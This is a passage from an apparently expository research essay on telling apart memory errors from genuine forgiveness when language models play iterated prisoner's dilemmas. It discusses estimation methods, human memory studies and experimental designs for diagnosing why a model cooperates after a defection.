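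A mistaken defection can also provoke the other player to retaliate, which puts a real defection by that player on the record. If the player that made the mistake follows a grim-trigger strategy and reads the record correctly, it will then defect for the rest of the game. A researcher who reads the transcript from the retaliation onward will see a vindictive player that remembers the history accurately.

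### Lapses and the traits they imitate

The next table lists some lapses and the traits a researcher might see in them.

| Lapse | Player's actual rule | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a recent defection | Tit-for-tat | Forgiveness |
| Reads cooperation as defection | Tit-for-tat | Unprovoked hostility |
| Takes the round before last for the last one | Tit-for-tat | Delayed revenge |
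| Swaps the two players' moves | Tit-for-tat | Stubbornness |
| Finds a defection that never happened | Grim trigger | Growing distrust |
| Overlooks the only defection | Grim trigger | Forgiveness |
| Adds its own defections to the other player's | Majority rule | Vindictiveness |
| Misses the last round | Cooperate until the last round, then defect | Unconditional cooperation |

Some measures of character are especially sensitive to rare errors. Fontana and colleagues scored a model as "nice" in a game if it wasn't the first to defect, so a single mistaken defection could change its score for the whole 100-round game. GPT-3.5 had the lowest niceness scores of the three models they tested, though its average stayed above 0.5 even against an opponent that never defected.

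A tit-for-tat player that misread only 0.7% of the moves would average 0.5 against that opponent, which would make it look like a player that defects first in half its games. The same player would look almost perfectly peaceful on "troublemaking", another of the study's measures, scoring just 0.007. Troublemaking is how often a player defects when it has not been provoked. The study didn't trace individual defections to misreadings, so GPT-3.5's own score may have had another cause.

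### Estimating strategies from moves

Fontana and colleagues also used strategy frequency estimation, a method that economists developed for experiments with people. It starts from a list of candidate strategies and estimates what share of players follows each one. It assumes that players sometimes depart from their strategy by mistake, which economists call a tremble.

For each strategy, the researcher works out what it would have done in every round, given the actual history, and counts how many of the player's moves match. If a player makes T moves, F_s of them match strategy s, and the player trembles with probability ε in each round, then the probability of its moves under that strategy is

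(1 − ε)^F_s × ε^(T − F_s).

The researcher weights this by the strategy's share of the population, ρ_s, and adds up the results for all strategies on the list:

probability of one player's moves = Σ_s ρ_s (1 − ε)^F_s ε^(T − F_s).

The estimates are the shares and tremble rate that best explain all players' moves together. As James Bland points out in a textbook chapter, *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, only the number of trembles matters, not the rounds in which they happened. This is because the method assumes that trembles are independent and equally likely in every round.

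The method works well if errors meet this assumption. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested it on simulated players whose strategies they knew, the estimates were consistent with the true share of each strategy. But if a model misreads its record more often as the record grows, the errors cluster late in the game, and the method can identify the wrong strategy.

Suppose a model follows tit-for-tat for 100 rounds against an opponent that defects 20 times before the last round. The model retaliates against all 5 defections in the first 25 rounds. Later, with a longer record to read, it overlooks 12 of the other 15.

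| Candidate | Matching moves | Mismatches early | Mismatches later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 88 | 0 | 12 |
| Always cooperate | 92 | 5 | 3 |

With a tremble rate of 10%, always cooperate makes these moves 9^4 = 6,561 times as likely as tit-for-tat does, so the estimate would look very certain. The 8% of moves that don't match always cooperate wouldn't raise suspicion either, because Bland estimated tremble rates of 3% to 14% from a well-known set of experiments with people. The formula ignores the timing of the moves, which is the only evidence that the model began as a strict tit-for-tat player.

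Errors can also depend on one another. A model that misreads the entry for round 12 while choosing its move in round 40 may well misread it again in round 41, when the prompt is almost the same. The method would treat the repeated error as two independent pieces of evidence.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, Bland (2020) compared 60 versions of the method and preferred one in which the distribution of tremble rates differs between strategies. That version suits comparing tit-for-tat with grim trigger, because grim trigger depends on more of the record. Allowing the tremble rate to rise during a game would require a further change to the method.

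Fontana and colleagues partly avoided the problem by showing their models only the ten most recent rounds, so the record stopped growing after round ten. Against opponents that cooperated at random, Llama 3's play was closest to grim trigger unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played something like grim trigger against opponents that cooperated in up to about 60% of rounds, and something like always cooperate against more cooperative ones.

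A grim-trigger player can't punish a defection that has dropped out of its short window. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, a ten-round window has a 35% chance of containing no defections, so a perfect grim-trigger player would cooperate in about a third of rounds and appear forgiving. At 70% cooperation, that chance is only 3%, so the window can't explain why Llama 2 became so cooperative at around that level.

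No method can identify the strategies of two players who cooperate throughout. Fudenberg and colleagues note that errors help by producing situations that wouldn't otherwise arise.

The same difficulty affects studies of people who play against AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) estimated that 55.6% of human players followed grim trigger when they could communicate with the AI only before the game. With repeated communication, that share was 43.2 percentage points lower, and 40.1% always cooperated. Grim trigger and always cooperating differ only after someone has defected, so the estimated shift depends on how players acted after a defection, including whether they remembered it.

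### Forgetful people

Psychologists and economists ran into these problems long before anyone tested language models. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the dilemma either without interruption or with a turn of the card game Memory after each round. Without interruption, most students used what the study calls Pavlovian strategies, which repeat a move after a good payoff and switch after a bad one. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which became more common when the card game taxed students' memory.

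Milinski and Wedekind had predicted that players with less memory to spare would use generous tit-for-tat, the simpler strategy. Forgetting could also have contributed, because a strict tit-for-tat player who forgets some defections would count as generous. But forgetting can't easily make a Pavlovian player look generous. After exploiting a cooperator, a Pavlovian player normally defects again, while a generous tit-for-tat player always returns to cooperation, and occasional memory lapses wouldn't reverse that difference.

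Researchers can disagree about which strategy players are using. In an earlier study from 1996, the same two researchers concluded that players were Pavlovian because they rarely cooperated after defecting against a cooperator. Fudenberg and colleagues object that these players also rarely cooperated after mutual defection, when a Pavlovian player would have cooperated, so their moves look more like a form of grim trigger.

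Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, measured memory errors directly. They showed 216 participants a series of simulated partners, each of whom cooperated or defected at random, and paid the participants for correctly recalling what each partner had done last. Participants made errors in 9.5% of trials with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10, and 24.0% with 15. The last figure is close to the 25% expected from someone who remembers half the answers and guesses the rest.

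Participants forgot cooperation and defection about equally often. A tit-for-tat player with this kind of memory would forgive some defections and punish some cooperation, so it would look erratic rather than generous.

Stevens and colleagues then simulated populations in which nine strategies competed and the more successful ones spread. When the simulated players forgot at the rates measured with 10 and 15 partners, always defect took over in 83% of runs and grim trigger in 17%. At the end, players cooperated in 6.2% of interactions. Some of the defection came from grim-trigger players that would have cooperated if they had remembered correctly.

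These error rates don't carry over to language models, which have the record in front of them and usually face one opponent. The type of memory task may matter more. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that people used strategies less well when they had to keep updating other information in memory, but not when they only had to retain it. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested were similarly weak at keeping a running total.

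A researcher can identify mistakes with certainty only in a game with one correct way to play. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) created one by having people play against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger. In each of three groups, 40% to 54% of people cooperated at least once after defecting. By then the computer would defect for the rest of the game, so cooperating earned them 15 points instead of 30. Against a human partner, the same move could have looked like an attempt to reconcile.

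The experiment also showed that researchers can mistake a plan for an error. Many people cooperated for a while and then suddenly defected. An earlier study of games between people had treated this pattern as an error, but Duffy and colleagues think these players were trying to guess the last round and defect in it. This was a poor plan because the game was equally likely to end after any round.

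### Whether errors belong to the disposition

One could object that the distinction between errors and dispositions makes no practical difference. Suppose a company always runs a model in the same harness, and the model overlooks 10% of defections in every game. Other players can plan on getting away with one defection in ten, whatever the reason, and "generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1" predicts the system's moves perfectly. On this view, the system's errors are part of its behaviour, just as a forgetful person's lapses are part of how that person treats others.

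People care about the reason for a move when they know it. In *It's the Thought That Counts* (2015), Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber repeated the experiment with random errors but showed players what their partners had meant to do. Most players responded only to the intention, and cooperation was about as high as in games without errors.

A misreading is harder to interpret than an accidental move. A tit-for-tat player that mistakes cooperation for defection intends to retaliate, so knowing its intention would make it seem more hostile, even though its rule is to treat cooperators well.

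A model that overlooks some defections can behave the same as one that forgives them until the harness changes. Suppose each cooperates after 10% of defections when given a long transcript, which is then replaced with a short table that shows the last move clearly. If the first model now notices every defection, it will retaliate every time, while the second will still forgive 10%. "Cooperates after 10% of defections" would then describe only the second model.

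Llama 2's return to cooperation disappeared with a ten-round window, which shows that changing how much history a model sees can greatly affect its behavior. This affects people too. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, researchers controlled how many past rounds people could see. Cooperation rose sharply when they could see any history and was highest with two rounds. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues tested showed a similar peak.

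Someone defending the objection could reply that the disposition belongs to the model and the harness together. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can call Llama 2 forgiving only if they also say what record of the game it was given.

Even in a fixed harness, forgiveness that comes from misreading the record can behave differently from forgiveness that is part of a strategy. If a model overlooks 2% of defections when the record is short and 20% when it is long, no single value of q describes it, and an opponent could benefit from saving its defections for late in the game. A model that reads the record correctly and forgives 10% of defections at random could not be exploited this way.

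## Experiments that separate memory errors from dispositions

To find out whether a model forgave a defection or overlooked it, an experimenter has to change the task or the record. Most ways of doing this can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure.

### One move for each situation

A researcher can leave out the long record, as Pal and colleagues did when they described a single previous round and asked for the next move. Their prompt gave the payoffs, both players' last moves and the points each had earned. They labeled the options L and R and did not mention cooperation. They asked five models for a move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes, 50 times in each situation. The table shows how many times four of the five models cooperated.

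| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Claude played Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after the other player has exploited it. GPT-4o played the memory-one version of grim trigger. Gemini's answers resembled the Pavlovian strategy that Milinski and Wedekind found in students, and Llama's resembled generous tit-for-tat. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and the Pavlovian strategy, cooperating 27 times out of 50 after it had exploited the other player.

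With only one round in the prompt, a model can't lose count or mistake an old round for the latest one. It could still misread that round, but this would not easily explain why Llama cooperated 13 times after CD and 28 times after DD. A tit-for-tat player that misread defections at a fixed rate would cooperate equally often after CD and DD, and one that swapped the two players' moves would never cooperate after DD.

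But Llama's forgiveness depended on the prompt's wording. Pal and colleagues added one line saying that the interaction would end with a certain probability after each round. Llama switched to grim trigger at all four probabilities tested, from 1% to 50%. The prompt's record of the previous round was unchanged, so a longer or harder record can't explain the switch.

The researchers also tried a version with two previous rounds, which has 21 situations: the opening move, four possible outcomes after one round and 16 after two. Claude had always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it saw only one round, but with two rounds visible it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round. Claude can't simply have confused the order of the rounds, because it also defected whenever the exploitation came last. Llama's result is less clear. The paper first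 lists it among the models that always defected after being exploited, then says it cooperated unless it had been exploited twice in a row. The second description fits better with the paper's remark that Llama was very cooperative in this version.

If one extra round can change a model's rule, a hundred might change it much more. Researchers can't test every long history, since ten rounds already have more than a million possible sequences of outcomes. In the live games by Pal and colleagues, no model defected before the last round, so the models never had to apply their rules for responding to a defection. A researcher could test those rules by ending records of 1, 10, 50 and 100 rounds with the same final round.

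### Strategies written as programs

A model can also write its strategy as a program before the game starts, which the harness then runs. If the code is correct, the program finds the last move and counts past moves without error, however long the game lasts.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, then had GPT-4o translate all the descriptions into Python. They chose this method because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

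The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. With the simplest prompt, cooperative programs earned almost 3 points a round against each other. When the researchers reversed 10% of all moves at random, the average fell to 2.62 points for GPT-4o's cooperative programs and 2.07 for Claude's. Two tit-for-tat programs would average 2.25 points with the same noise. The programs had access to the moves actually played, so the losses came from their rules and not from a misread record. Claude's rules were evidently poor at recovering from accidental defections. Their average rose to 2.51 points when Claude had first planned its strategy for a realistic scenario described without the language of game theory.

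A program also lets researchers test far more situations than they could test on the model directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,216 programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote half of its programs under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group. The researchers ran every program against every possible history of its opponents' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds. A player could see only how many opponents had cooperated, so there were 4 possibilities per round and 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories.

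In a public goods game, the programs Claude wrote to serve the group cooperated in 68% of these situations, compared with 67% for GPT's and 39% for Gemini's. Gemini's typical program was closest to one that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, while the other two models' programs were closer to requiring only one opponent to have cooperated. The models had no game record to read, so differences in how well they read one can't have caused this gap.

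In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read each other's code. After every match, the models saw the result and their opponent's code, then wrote new programs. Over ten matches, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat. Each program used the record exactly during a match, but the model had to interpret earlier results itself between matches, so memory errors could return then.

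### Why a program may differ from live play

A program shows a model's stated strategy, which may differ from how the model plays. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs often compared the two players' total points. Code computes these totals without error, but a model playing live would have to add up the points itself unless the harness printed them. The program can therefore follow a rule that the model couldn't reliably carry out.

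Asking a model for a strategy may also lead it to reproduce a well-known one. Willis and colleagues (2025) noticed that the strategies remained typical of game theory even when the prompt disguised the game. A model that recommends tit-for-tat, as many textbooks do, may still respond differently when it sees an actual defection in round 40.

Errors in the code can cause further differences. In the 2025 study, the researchers repaired faulty programs by hand if the intention was clear. GPT-4o may also have changed some of Claude's ideas when translating them. The 2026 study included programs with mistaken logic as long as they ran. Models can't always tell what a strategy program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed several models 239 such programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of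 the time.

Replaying live games through the model's own program would show how far the program's moves differ from the model's. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) used a similar method to label its agents' strategies. It fed each game's history to standard strategies from a public software library and counted how often their moves matched the agent's. If the model follows its own program early in the game but departs from it as the record grows, memory errors or drift are likely. If it departs at the first defection, the program probably never described its play.

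### Questions about the same record

Fontana and colleagues used comprehension questions to measure average accuracy in separate games, so their results can't show whether a model had misread the record when it made a particular move. Testing that requires asking the model about the same record it used to choose the move.

Suppose a model cooperates after 20 of 100 defections. The experimenter also asks each time what the other player did in the last round.

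| Answer | Rounds | Rounds in which the model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 6 |
| Wrong | 15 | 14 |

The model cooperated in 7% of the rounds it answered correctly and 93% of the rounds it answered incorrectly. Most of its apparent forgiveness would therefore come from defections it had overlooked. Even the 7% may overstate how often it forgives defections it remembers, because a player that guesses between two moves is right half the time. If all 15 wrong answers were guesses, about 15 of the correct answers were probably guesses too, and those could account for all six cooperative moves in the correctly answered rounds.

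The correctly answered rounds may also be an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a model forgives 40% of defections by friendly opponents and none by hostile ones. If the data contain 100 of each, it forgives 20% overall. A single defection is easy to miss in a friendly record, so suppose the model answers correctly in only half of the friendly cases but in all the hostile ones. In the correctly answered rounds, it then forgives 20 of 150 defections, or 13%. The model looks less forgiving because the analysis has removed half of the friendly cases, the only ones in which it forgives. Comparing rounds with the same opponent and a similar record length would reduce this bias.

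Asking the model a question can also change its move. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 began to take turns only when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move first. Asking the question in a separate call, on a copy of the prompt, keeps it from affecting the move, but the phrasing can still affect the answer. GPT-4 recognised the alternating pattern two rounds earlier when the prompt described it as an observer rather than a player.

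Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether two small models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, acted on facts they could report. The models had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Messages told them when a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now open or closed. When Qwen3 8B acted without reasoning, it made 112 forbidden attempts on the log files it had to sort, and 106 of these involved a file that the record listed as locked, with no later change. Yet it answered questions about such files almost perfectly on saved prompts of the same kind.

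The researchers then took pairs of prompts that differed in one lock and copied hidden states from one prompt to the other. The model's action depended strongly on the hidden states for the history, while its answer depended mostly on those for the question. The file task isn't a game and the models are small, but if the same split occurred in a prisoner's dilemma, the model would act on a misread history in some rounds where it answered the question correctly.

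### Supplying the facts

The harness can state the last move instead of asking whether the model knows it. A line just before the request could read "This is round 42. Last round you cooperated and the other player defected. The other player has defected 3 times in 41 rounds." If the model then stops cooperating after defections, its earlier forgiveness probably came from failing to find or count those defections.

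The line also makes the defection more prominent, so a model that had read the record correctly might retaliate just because the prompt mentions the defection twice. To check for this, the experimenter can add a line that draws attention to the defection without stating it, such as "Check the other player's last move before you answer." If this line has the same effect, attention explains the change better than missing information does.

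Persistent cooperation is also ambiguous, because a model may fail to use a fact even when its prompt states it. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their models an accurate table of every file's lock status just before the command. The share of Qwen3 8B's attempted moves that were forbidden fell from 49% to 32%, but it tried to move more files, so the number of forbidden attempts rose from 21 to 32 in 400 prompts. When the model reasoned for itself, the share was 6%. In a game, a model could similarly cooperate without taking into account a defection stated in its prompt.

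Labels can help a model keep track of events that look alike. When Mouseli and Moayedi numbered the announcements by their place in the sequence, Qwen3 8B with reasoning made half as many forbidden moves after a file had just been locked (13 instead of 26, out of 75). The labels didn't indicate which files were locked. Numbering the rounds in a game record may help in a similar way.

The harness should supply only facts about the past. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. This rules out a simple misunderstanding of the opponent, but defecting throughout also earned the most points, because the opponent was guaranteed never to retaliate.

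### Altering one entry

An experimenter can also keep the prompt the same except for one move by the other player, and measure how much the model's choice changes:

effect of round k = P(cooperate if the other player cooperated in round k) − P(cooperate if the other player defected in round k).

For strict tit-for-tat, the effect is 1 for the latest round and 0 for all earlier ones. For a player that always cooperates, it is 0 for every round. Liu and colleagues replaced most of the record at once, so they could show that its content mattered but not which rounds mattered.

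*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) used this method on 38,400 decisions. It kept the earlier conversation, set the partner's recorded move to A or B, and paired each version with one of two standard messages from the partner. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the partner's move from the effect of its message.

The size of the effect doesn't distinguish memory errors from forgiveness. A tit-for-tat player that overlooks 20% of defections and one that forgives 20% both have an effect of 0.8 for the latest round. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to test whether the effect changes with the length or layout of the record. If the effect is 0.8 with a record of 100 rounds and 1 with a record of two rounds, overlooked defections are more likely to be the cause, though the player could also have a rule for forgiving long-standing partners.

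Copying can make a model look responsive when it isn't. If both players' options are called Cooperate and Defect, changing the other player's move to Defect also puts that word near the end of the prompt, so a model that repeats recent words would look like a tit-for-tat player. The very small models that Gumaan tested mostly kept their original preferences when the record described a failed move without naming it. Giving the two players different names for their options would prevent this kind of copying.

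Edits to old rounds can also make the record misleading. If an experimenter adds a defection by the opponent in round 12 of a friendly 50-round game, the record still shows the model cooperating in rounds 13 to 50. The model may then respond as if it had already chosen not to retaliate. Editing the latest round avoids this problem, as long as the harness also corrects the payoffs and totals.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) instead changed the opponent's behaviour during a game. Two firms chose how much to produce, and producing less was the cooperative choice. The researchers forced the opponent to raise its output to 5.625 units in round 6 and lower it to 2.5 in round 7. The agent responded with 5 units and then 3.75, the output per firm that would maximise joint profit. The agent reacted to the betrayal before returning to cooperation, so it can't have overlooked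 the betrayal. Retaliation followed by reconciliation is therefore better evidence of forgiveness than immediate cooperation, though the paper reports only a single demonstration.

If a model writes out its reasoning, an experimenter can also swap the reasoning between two versions of a record. Mouseli and Moayedi did this with 114 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was listed as locked. Qwen3 8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for that version. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though the prompt still listed the file as locked. If a game-playing model behaves this way, its written reasoning is a good place to look for misread moves, since an error there will probably affect the model's next move.

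### Testing the claim "this model is forgiving"

A researcher first has to define "forgiving". *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* measures how often a player cooperates right after a defection. Fontana and colleagues also count how often a player keeps punishing an opponent that has gone back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat never forgives by the first measure, but by the second it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* reports the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection. For one type of agent, this chance rose from 9% to 22% when players could exchange messages. The design below uses the first measure because overlooked defections affect it most directly.

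Suppose a model plays 300 games of 100 rounds against a scripted opponent, without knowing how long the games last. The opponent defects once per game, at a random point between rounds 10 and 90. In 20% of games, the model cooperates in the round after the defection. The experimenter saves the prompt from that round in each game and checks that the harness recorded the defection and parsed the model's reply correctly. Using one prompt per game keeps the observations independent, and the standard error of the 20% rate is about 2.3 percentage points.

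The model then receives several versions of each saved prompt in separate calls. The table shows the results to expect if a single cause explains all of the cooperation. The figures are cooperation rates, except in the first row.

| Version of the prompt | Overlooks defections | Forgives them | Copies its own past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the other player did last | About 80% correct | Nearly 100% correct | Nearly 100% correct |
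| States the last move before the request | Near 0% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Shows only the last round | Near 0% | About 20% | Hard to predict |
| Changes the model's moves before the last round to defections | About 20% | About 20% | Well below 20% |
| Changes the opponent's defection to cooperation | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The last row checks whether the model's move depends on what the other player just did. If the model cooperates in only 20% of these prompts too, it doesn't, and the model is neither forgiving nor retaliating. In the row above it, the scripted opponent keeps the edited record plausible, but a forgiving model may still respond to the invented defections attributed to it, for example by treating the opponent's defection as deserved. A small change in that row is therefore weak evidence of copying.

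A real model may do several of these things at once. Suppose it cooperates in 20% of the original prompts and in 8% when the harness states the last move. If the added line corrects every misreading and changes nothing else, the model forgives 8% of the defections it notices. The share it overlooks, a, then follows from

0.20 = a + (1 − a) × 0.08,

which gives a = 0.13. The model should therefore answer about 87% of the questions correctly. If it answers 99% correctly, the added line probably worked by drawing attention to the defection, or the model could report the defection but often didn't use it when choosing a move.

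To check whether a model cooperates after a defection because it fails to use the record, the experimenter can let it reason before it moves. Such cooperation should then become rarer, while a forgiving model should mention the defection and cooperate anyway. But Liu and colleagues found that reasoning can also change how cooperative a model is, so a drop in cooperation isn't enough to show that the model had been failing to use the record. It also helps to tell the model that players sometimes make mistakes, which gives a forgiving model a reason to cooperate more often but doesn't help a model use the record.

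Another comparison is to run the model's own program on the same 300 records. If the program cooperates after about 20% of isolated defections, that supports the explanation that the model is forgiving. If it always retaliates, the model's cooperation in live play is more likely to be a lapse, although the model may play differently from the strategy it wrote.

The experimenter should repeat the main comparisons with defections early and late in the game, and with the record in another format, as in the audits proposed in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. If the cooperation rate stays near 20% throughout and the model reports the defections correctly, forgiveness is the best explanation. A claim of forgiveness should still name the instructions the model received, because one line about when the game would end stopped Llama 3.3 from forgiving at all.
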